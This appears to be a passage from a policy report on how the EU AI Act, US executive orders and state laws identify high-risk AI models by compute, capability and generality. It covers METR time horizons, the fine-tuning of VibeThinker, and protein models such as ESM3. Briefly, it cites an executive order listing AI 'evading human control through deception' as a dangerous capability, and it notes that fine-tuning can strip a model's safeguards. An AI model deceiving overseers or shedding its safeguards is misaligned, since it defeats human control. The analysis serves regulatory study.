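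Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models in March 2025 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023. The latest figures, from 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

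### How long a threshold in hours would last

If the Commission set a fixed threshold of T hours, the best public models would pass it after

months = 3.6 × log₂(T / 27)

assuming that the trend continues. The last column shows the result with the seven-month doubling time from 2025.

| Threshold | Months from November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 2 | 4 |
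| 160 hours (a working month) | 9 | 18 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 | 43 |

A one-week threshold would therefore cover the best models by January 2027, and a one-month threshold would cover them by late August 2027. Cheaper models would follow, so a low threshold would soon cover many models well behind the frontier. A high threshold would cover no models for a year or two, not even the most autonomous ones already available.

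A relative threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better. If the Commission set the threshold at a quarter of the leading model's horizon, today's leading model would meet it until the longest horizon had doubled twice, which takes about seven months. That is only slightly longer than the six months a designated provider must wait before asking for a reassessment.

A model's time horizon in hours is also much less certain than the rate at which horizons grow. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a model measured at 27 hours, the range would be 12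 to 62 hours. At the current pace, such an error would shift the date on which models pass a threshold by only about four months, so it matters less for a forecast than for a decision about an individual model.

Time horizons also depend on the choice of statistical model. METR (2026) found in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A cut-off at a fraction of the leader's horizon would represent different gaps in ability at different levels. Another problem is that few people complete long tasks under test conditions.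 In METR's January set of tasks, only 5 of the 31 longest had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

### Whether the time horizon measures autonomy

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They are useful for assessing some systemic risks, because carrying out a long cyberattack requires many of the same skills. They are less informative about work that requires deciding what to do and judging whether the result is good. The November update included some tasks of that kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

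Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons overstate what AI can do in real jobs. He compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He used extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, and a company's internal tasks depend on background knowledge that the test tasks avoid. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to interpret a 27-hour horizon as several days of ordinary work.

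These problems are less serious for designation than for forecasting. The Commission mainly needs to know whether a model is close to the most advanced ones, and it can compare time horizons measured on the same tasks even if the estimates in hours are too high. It would also need other tests, because a long horizon shows that an agent can finish difficult work without help but doesn't show whether it stays within its instructions.

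### Tools belong to a system, but the Act designates a model

METR tests a model together with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Before the main test, METR adjusts this set-up on a small group of practice tasks. The time horizon describes the model and scaffold together, so a better scaffold can increase it without any change to the model.

The Act, however, treats models and systems separately. Recital 97 describes a model as a component that needs others, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission considers an AI agent to be, typically, a system containing at least one general-purpose model. It can designate only the model, not the agent, as posing systemic risk. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre,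 similarly classes prompting, scaffolding and access to tools as techniques that leave the model unchanged, but counts training a model to use tools as a change to the model.

Criterion (e) expressly mentions the tools a model has access to, so the Commission has to consider them as well as the model's skill at using them. The best approach is probably to test each model with the strongest publicly available scaffold that suits it. This measures what customers can do with the model, and prevents a provider from getting a low score by testing it with poor tools. A private scaffold that a single customer had spent months building would be harder to justify, because few others could get the same results.

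The ability to use good software is part of the model, so it counts when deciding whether the model has enough ability to need supervision. The provider may object that this would make it responsible for other people's software. The objection has some merit for open-weight models, whose developers cannot control what users connect to them, but the decision at this stage is about the model's ability.

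Timing is a harder problem because a new scaffold can make a model much more capable months after its release. The scaffold takes no training compute, so the provider has nothing to notify. The Commission would have to retest promising models whenever tools improved. METR's tests normally take at least one or two weeks, and METR does not cover every important release. But METR gives the AI Office technical assistance, so the Office would not have to develop such tests from scratch.

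### The one-third rule for modified models

When another company trains an existing model further, the Commission has to establish who is responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator for such a change is that

compute used for the modification > compute used for the original model / 3

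The rule is proportional because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a fixed figure of a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for one without.

A company that passes the one-third mark has limited duties if the original model was not classified as having systemic risk. It must mainly document its own changes and the data it used. If the original was classified as having systemic risk, the modified model automatically is too, and the company must meet all the additional duties. A modified model can also enter the category through its total compute, because the guidelines include the compute used to train the original model. If the original took at least 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, any modification that uses more than a third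 as much compute brings the total above 10^25 FLOP.

This threshold is very high for large models. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute to modify Llama than the Act's threshold for a new model without becoming a provider under this indicator. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which is intended mainly for the future.

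### VibeThinker under the one-third rule

The small Alibaba model that Weibo started from has about 1.5 billion parameters. Alibaba trained models of this size and generation on about 18 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (1.54 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

before some additional training in mathematics that adds little to the total. One third of that is about 5.7 × 10^22.

Weibo's $7,800 would pay for about 3,900 hours on one advanced chip at $2 an hour. With a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, of which training uses 40%, this comes to

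3,900 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP

or about 3% of the original compute. Weibo would have had to spend ten times as much to reach one third. By this measure it is not a provider, even though its model went from solving almost none of the competition problems to solving four-fifths of them.

The Commission could still argue that the change in capabilities was significant, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the guidelines are not binding. But the case weakens the reasoning behind the figure. The guidelines place duties on those who make large modifications on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such modifications would change the systemic risk, which implies that smaller changes are easier to foresee. An increase of more than 70 percentage points with 3% of the compute suggests that they are not, at least for narrow skills.

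### A test based on changes in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues would look at how differently the modified model behaves. They offer two ways to measure this. One compares capability profiles, which are a model's estimated levels in four broad areas of cognitive ability, and adds up the differences:

d = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not publish a profile for VibeThinker, but suppose the original model is at level 2 in each of four areas and the extra training raises one of them to 5. The distance, which is the sum of the differences, is then 3. A different modification that raises all four areas from 2 to 3 has a distance of 4, so it counts as a bigger change. Using only the largest single difference would reverse the order, with 3 for the first modification and 1 for the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues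 prefer the sum because general-purpose models are defined by their range and successive changes in the same direction add up. However, the sum gives less weight to a large improvement in one dangerous skill.

The other method compares the two models' answers to individual questions:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same scores would give the same answer. A κ of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. In the mathematics competition, the original model was right 6.7% of the time and VibeThinker 80.3%. Treating wrong answers as never matching by chance, expected agreement is 0.067 × 0.803, or about 5.4%. The models could both be right on at most 6.7% of the problems. Even if all of VibeThinker's mistakes, another 19.7%, were identical to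 the original's, observed agreement would be only 26.4%. The highest possible κ is therefore

(0.264 − 0.054) / (1 − 0.054) ≈ 0.22

On these problems, the two models are almost unrelated. The result depends on the choice of questions, and a general knowledge test might show much less change. The version of the formula for questions that aren't multiple-choice is also untested.

Neither method is enough to reach a decision yet, because Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. They recognise that full testing would burden companies that modify models. As a simpler alternative, they suggest experiments to measure how well compute, data or cost predicts changes in behaviour for each common training technique, with limits set accordingly. These experiments would provide the evidence that the one-third figure lacks. A single figure for all techniques is unlikely to work, because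 some fine-tuning methods achieve the same effect with far less compute than others, and removing abilities is much easier than adding them.

Capability profiles would also miss the removal of a model's safeguards, which adds no capabilities but makes the model answer requests it used to refuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding the model's tendencies to its profile but leave the details to future work.

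The framework is meant to show when a modified model is a new one, not whether it poses systemic risk, but it would still help with designation by identifying who should be responsible for the modified model. If a modifier stays below the one-third threshold and the Commission does not treat it as a provider, the remaining option is to designate the original model because of its adaptability. The duties would then fall on the original provider, which did not make the change and, if the model is open-weight, may not know about it.

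## ESM3, a protein model below the threshold

Criterion (d) of Annex XIII covers the types of data a model takes in and produces, and gives biological sequences as an example. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, works with these sequences. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and under its guidelines ESM3 is probably not one, however capable it is.

### How ESM3 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3, which the US company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, represents a protein's sequence, structure and function as tokens. It learned to predict tokens that were hidden during training. A user can enter part of a sequence, the positions of a few atoms or keywords for the desired function, and the model fills in the rest.

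Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, used ESM3 to design new green fluorescent proteins, which biologists use to make cells glow. They made some of the designs in the laboratory and found a bright one that shares only 58% of its amino acids with the closest known protein. More than 500 million years of evolution separate natural fluorescent proteins that differ this much.

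The model comes in three sizes, with about 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, while the other two run on EvolutionaryScale's servers with safety filters. In a test described in the supplement to the journal version of the same paper (Hayes, 2025), the models had to generate proteins with certain amino acids in exact positions. After fine-tuning, the largest model solved 66% of the tasks and the smallest 19%.

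### Whether protein models add to the risk of an attack

A model that can design useful proteins might also help someone design harmful ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers of models like ESM3 should have to assess and reduce this risk. It divides a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. It bases these judgements, which it describes as subjective, on the model's documentation rather than experiments.

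Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly warn in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* that biological tools could help at several stages of developing a weapon. Halstead suggests in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may be more dangerous than chatbots, which have received most of the attention.

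Others doubt that today's tools make much difference. Qureshi and colleagues report that *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes them as unlikely to add to real-world risk and points out that there are few robust models for assessing it. A 2025 US National Academies report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, found that current biological models have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease.

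Part of the disagreement is about how small advantages combine. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues would count a tool as a meaningful risk only if it changed the outcome by itself. Qureshi and colleagues reply that several small improvements can add up. If each of the seven steps independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. Raising four of the steps to 60% gives 0.6^4 × 0.5^3, or about 1.6%, which is about twice as high. The arithmetic is correct, but if one step is almost impossible for most people, doubling the overall chance still leaves it close to zero. Nobody has measured how much ESM3 helps at any step.

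EvolutionaryScale also took precautions with the open version, removing 10.6 million sequences related to viruses or to organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, along with 14% of the function keywords. Hayes compared the filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Filtering lowered the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but hardly changed it for other proteins. The outside experts who reviewed the release all agreed that its benefits greatly outweighed any risks.

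Qureshi and colleagues weaken their case by not discussing this filtering, even though they chose the open version because it is the easiest for a malicious user to obtain. The filtering does not prove that the model is safe, however, since other people can train an open-weight model further. Few developers take such precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of biological models that are not large language models.

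The evidence supports a duty to assess the risk more strongly than a duty to restrict access. An assessment could show whether the sceptics are right, whereas restricting access would hinder medical research for an uncertain benefit.

### Does ESM3 count as general-purpose?

ESM3 easily meets one part of the definition in Article 3(63), because other software can use its output in many ways. It is less clear whether ESM3 displays "significant generality" and is competent at a wide range of distinct tasks. It can write new protein sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that fits a given structure and identify a protein's function. These tasks all belong to one scientific field, and the Act doesn't specify whether generality within a single field is enough.

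The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII fits both a broad and a narrow reading. It seems to support the broad one, since listing such sequences would be odd if no biological model could qualify, but it could also apply to a chatbot that reads and writes protein sequences. Recital 110, which includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, also fits a narrow reading, because language models can lower those barriers.

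The best argument for counting ESM3 as general-purpose is Recital 98, which covers models that have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as with the hidden tokens that ESM3 learns to predict. All three sizes of ESM3 therefore meet these criteria. Read literally, however, the recital would also cover a large enough weather model, and it can't override Article 3(63). Recital 99 lists text, audio, images and video as typical outputs of general-purpose models, though only as examples.

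The Commission's guidelines use a much narrower test, which requires more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. They single out language on the grounds that models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output supports such a wide range of abilities. Their examples of models that are too narrow include those for chess and for physical systems.

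Under this test ESM3 is outside the category, so the Commission does not consider whether its capabilities are comparable to those of the most advanced models. According to the law firm CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025), Melissa Hopkins also argued in 2025 that the Act emphasises biosecurity but that the focus on language may overlook biological models. *Risky Business*, from the US security organisation NTI, had assumed that the EU's disclosure rules for generative AI would include biological design tools.

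ESM3 receives some human language, although Qureshi and colleagues write that it receives none at any stage. Its function keywords come from a list of 68,103 English words and two-word phrases, and it can both take them as prompts and predict them. But choosing labels from a fixed list is much more limited than communicating or reasoning in language, so the keywords probably don't help ESM3 pass the test.

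The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission calls the language test "not an absolute rule", so a model that fails it may still qualify as an exception. Under EU case law, the Commission must justify departing from its own published guidelines, but using an exception they contain would hardly be a departure. The test therefore creates a strong presumption against designating ESM3 but does not prohibit it.

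Article 2(6) may be a separate obstacle to designating the open version, because it exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. EvolutionaryScale released that version for academic researchers, but it also offers ESM3 commercially, so it's unclear whether the exemption would apply.

### Which version took 10^24 FLOP to train

Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens. From this they conclude that even the smallest version is ten times above the guidelines' figure of 10^23. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a very different result:

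6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

That is 165 times lower. Hayes and colleagues in fact give the figure of 1.07 × 10^24 for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters, as does EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*. The paper's supplement lists the compute for each model size.

| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Access |
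|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 times lower | Anyone can download it |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 4 times lower | Through EvolutionaryScale |
| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times higher | Through EvolutionaryScale |

The 771 billion tokens are the unique tokens in the full dataset. The large model was trained on many of them more than once, for a total of about 1.8 trillion tokens. With that total, the estimate is 6 × (9.85 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^12), or about 1.06 × 10^24, which agrees with the published figure. The open model was trained on less than half of the 771 billion, so its true compute is lower than even the corrected estimate.

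Only the large version therefore exceeds the guidelines' compute figure. The open version meets neither the compute requirement nor the language requirement, so it would still fail the test if the Commission dropped the language requirement. According to Orrick, the draft guidelines used a compute figure of 10^22, which the medium version would have met but the open version would not. Recital 98 does cover the open version, because its criterion is the number of parameters instead of compute.

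### Generality in four cognitive domains

A more direct approach would test what a model can do. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, selected four domains from a list of 14 cognitive abilities:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a body of information;
- comprehension and expression, or understanding ideas and putting them into words or another form;
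- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Burden and colleagues would use a set of more than 16,000 questions, each rated for how much of each ability it requires. A model's level in a domain is the difficulty at which it answers half the questions correctly. To keep the domains separate, they would leave out questions that require more of another ability than of the one being tested. They would adjust the scale to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. The regulator could then average the model's levels in the four domains or require a pass in a certain number of them. Burden and colleagues do not recommend a fixed threshold, but they use values between 3 and 4 in their examples.

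The procedure excludes models that can't receive instructions for flexible tasks, so a protein model would probably be ruled out before the test began. Instructions can be examples or sounds as well as text, so ESM3's lack of ordinary language would not automatically exclude it. The greater problem is that everything it produces describes a protein. A user can ask it for an enormous variety of proteins but can't ask it to summarise a report or solve an equation.

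If the regulator tested ESM3 anyway, it would need questions in a form that the model can process, and the existing set has none for proteins. Suppose someone wrote them, and ESM3 reached level 5 in generalising from examples but only level 1 in the other three domains. Its scores would be as follows:

- arithmetic mean: (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2
- geometric mean: (5 × 1 × 1 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 1.5
- harmonic mean: 4 / (1/5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.25

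All three are well below 3. Even with the arithmetic mean, the most lenient, ESM3 would need to reach level 9 in its best domain to score 3, and only one person in a billion would succeed at that level.

The framework is also stricter than Recital 98 for language models. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of the open ESM3, has an arithmetic mean of 2.85 and would also fall below a threshold of 3. A careful measurement of generality would thus support the Commission's decision to leave out protein models, though not its reliance on language to exclude them. But it would exclude dangerous specialist models along with harmless ones, because a model's generality is a poor indicator of the damage it could do in one field.

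### Evo 2, a larger open model

The language requirement matters more for Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, released with partners in February 2025. Arc reported that the model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA. That gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as the largest ESM3 and about a fifth of the 10^25 threshold. Evo 2 meets the guidelines' compute figure, and the only requirement it fails is the one on language. Anyone can download it, unlike the largest ESM3. Its developers, too, excluded some viruses from the training data, namely those that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

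Teran (2026) writes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that biological tools made "steady, incremental progress" in spring 2026, and considers the changes in policy more important. The next borderline case may be a model that combines biological data with ordinary language. If it could discuss proteins in English as well as design them, it would be much more likely to qualify as general-purpose, and criterion (d) would then apply without difficulty.

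The Act can also cover some of the risk indirectly. A chatbot may help people use specialised tools that they could not use alone, and criterion (e) directs the Commission to consider a general-purpose model's access to tools. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes a RAND exercise in which language models did not produce detailed weapons instructions but offered relevant guidance. The paper concludes that AI may lower the barriers to an attack without transforming the risk. However, supervising the chatbot would not reduce the risk from an expert who uses the protein model directly.

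### Designation under the current law

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. The quickest is for the Commission to read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b). This would need no new law, and the exception in the guidelines leaves room for it. But a court could well conclude that a model confined to proteins is not general-purpose.

The Commission would also have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Comparing a protein model with a chatbot makes little sense, and the separate thresholds for each type of data that criterion (d) mentions do not exist. Qureshi and colleagues cite a description of ESM3 as a frontier model, but it comes from Hayes and colleagues, who developed ESM3. In the developers' own tests of structure prediction, the largest ESM3 scored 0.88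 out of 1 and the open version scored 0.80, while AlphaFold 2, a model from 2021, scored 0.90.

The case for designation is therefore weakest for the version that anyone can download. Designating the largest model would probably not cover the open one, since EvolutionaryScale trained them separately. The company also could not withdraw copies that people already have. Designation would have more effect on a future model, whose provider could assess the risks before deciding whether to release it openly.

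### New guidelines or a new law

The Commission could instead revise its guidelines, which Orrick expects to evolve with the technology. Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language requirement, adding an exception to it or recognising models that perform many tasks within one field. Dropping the requirement would bring in Evo 2 and the largest ESM3, but not the open ESM3, which falls below even the 10^23 threshold for biological models in the former US executive order. A compute threshold low enough to include it would also include many small models of no particular concern.

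Recognising generality within a field would avoid this problem, but would require a limit to exclude harmless specialised models, such as weather models. New guidelines would only classify a model as general-purpose, which would give its provider duties such as technical documentation. The Commission would still have to designate the model before the provider had to assess systemic risks. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the language test.

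Amending the Act would provide a firmer basis. Qureshi and colleagues would let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. Changing Article 51 alone would not be enough, because Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to general-purpose models and Article 55 places the duties only on their providers. Legislators would also have to decide what a biological model should be compared with, since comparing its capabilities with a chatbot's would not show how dangerous it is.

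The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51. The main dispute in the spring negotiations was over machinery and medical devices, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Another amendment so soon seems unlikely, especially while experts disagree about how much risk biological models add.

### Export controls and the Biotech Act

The fourth remedy is to use other EU laws. The EU controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and its list includes some biotechnology but not the parameters of biological models. Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding these parameters, while noting that this would not stop misuse within the EU. Export controls would also do little about ESM3, because it comes from the United States and the controls generally exempt software that is already public. They would be more useful for a powerful European model that its developer kept private.

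The proposed European Biotech Act could include rules specific to biological models. The Commission opened a consultation on the Act on 4 August 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act*. It presented a proposal later that year, which was still under discussion in mid-2026. The proposal's AI provisions include guidance on using AI throughout the life of a medicine, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a Joint Research Centre study of 480 biological models. That guidance would not require developers to check whether a model could help with an attack.

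A follow-up document from the European Parliament (2026) lists Parliament's requests for an EU biosecurity register and an action plan on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission has also called for evidence on a second Biotech Act. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU Biotech Act II call for evidence submission* recommends pilot plants, training and common data standards, which concern industrial growth more than misuse.

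A specialised law is the most suitable of the four remedies for small open models like the open version of ESM3, because it could base duties on what a model can do with biological data rather than on its generality or compute. But knowing what to test is difficult. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that both the AI Act and the proposed Biotech Act presuppose methods for evaluating biological models that nobody has yet developed. Without agreed methods, each provider would have to choose its own tests and reviewers, as EvolutionaryScale did before it released the open ESM3.

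## Capability triggers in US law, company policies and research proposals

The EU's rules start with compute and assess capability model by model. American lawmakers have tried several times to write capability into the rule itself, but until 2026 each attempt ended with a test based on compute or money. AI companies have adopted capability thresholds that they apply to their own models.

### Dangerous performance in Executive Order 14110

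President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its capabilities. The model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to show "high levels of performance", or be easily modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception.

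This definition was broader than the AI Act's in two ways. It covered models that someone could easily modify to make them dangerous, so a developer could not rely on the abilities of the released version alone. It also ignored safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities met the definition even if it refused every harmful request. Under the AI Act, it is disputed whether a very well-protected model poses systemic risk. But the definition's minimum parameter count would have exempted a small model such as VibeThinker, which has 1.5 billion parameters, however well it performed.

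The order didn't specify how to test for dangerous performance. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting to the government. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In practice, therefore, compute determined which models developers had to report, even though the order defined the models of concern by their capabilities.

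The lower figure for biology applied whether or not a model was general-purpose, so it covered the largest ESM3 model, though not the open version.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The performance clause in SB 1047

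California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer to a workable capability test. The first draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as well as any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance on benchmarks" commonly used for the most advanced models. A model trained with less compute could therefore qualify without anyone having to designate it.

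Start-ups and open-source developers objected that the clause would eventually apply to them. The draft compared new models with those of 2024, so the standard would stay the same while the cost of meeting it fell. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2024 would be

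C = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

where t is the number of months since then. After four years, C is about 1.6 × 10^24. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and with computing getting cheaper by a factor of 1.35 a year, such a training run would cost roughly $330,000. A bill aimed at the largest companies would have covered models that a small university laboratory could afford.

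By the summer of 2024 Wiener had replaced the performance clause with a cost condition, so a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. This satisfied many of the start-ups, but it removed the only part of the definition that could cover a capable model trained with less compute. By the same cost estimate, training a model with exactly 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the new condition also excluded some models above the compute threshold.

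According to the California Legislature's summary, a later version of the bill provided for a Board of Frontier Models and for annual regulations, starting by January 2027, to update the definition of a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. The first draft would have answered part of that objection, but not for specialised models, which may score low on general benchmarks.

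SB 1047's clause would have kept dangerous models covered, but only by covering more and more harmless ones as well. The AI Act's standard, which rises with the most advanced models, avoids this problem for start-ups but lets dangerous older models drop out of the category.

### The state laws that passed

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places the most extensive duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained such a model and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue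 in the previous year.

New York's RAISE Act originally used training cost instead of revenue. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. The distillation clause addressed a gap in the EU's rules. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the law close to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states now use revenue only to define a large developer, so a company with no sales can still be a frontier developer with basic duties.

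The compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Counting reinforcement learning adds little to DeepSeek-R1's training compute, which is still 24 times below the threshold.

SB 53 does not let officials bring a model below the threshold under the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can amend the law. This is a sensible way to correct an outdated threshold, but it does not help with a single unusual model, which may be obsolete before a new definition takes effect.

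Capability matters at a later stage in SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework explaining the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lets developers choose the capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice similarly expects providers to define risk tiers in terms of capability, but only for models that already have systemic risk.

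### A classified test of cyber capabilities

In June 2026, the US government introduced a test based entirely on capability, without considering compute, cost or number of users. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials.

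A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who may include critical infrastructure operators. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or approval.

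Secrecy stops developers from training on the test questions or deliberately failing selected ones, as they can with public benchmarks. But it also prevents developers from predicting the result and outsiders from checking whether the threshold is reasonable. IAPS, a US think tank, pointed out that the order does not explain which factors determine coverage or how much the government will disclose. The EU would find it hard to copy this approach, since the Commission must give reasons for a designation and defend them in court.

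The test also covers only one type of danger, so it would miss a model that could help to design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service identified three other possible gaps in the order: developers might decline to participate, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The first is the most serious for models that compute thresholds miss. DeepSeek, for example, has little reason to give the NSA access to an unreleased model, and the agency can't test the model without it. The NSA could test an open-weight model after release, but that would be too late for early access.

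It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly finalised it in early August but did not publish it. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. If officials can require such a suspension, the assessment matters to any American developer, whatever the order says about licensing.

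### Who would be covered by the federal bills?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal that covered systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would have made updates much harder than in the EU, where the Commission can change its threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

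Three more recent proposals would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Of these, the FRONTIER Act is the most explicit about developers. The bill, introduced in July 2026, sets duties that depend on the size of the company, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focused on only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. The bill therefore considers both the model and the company behind it, much as the state laws do.

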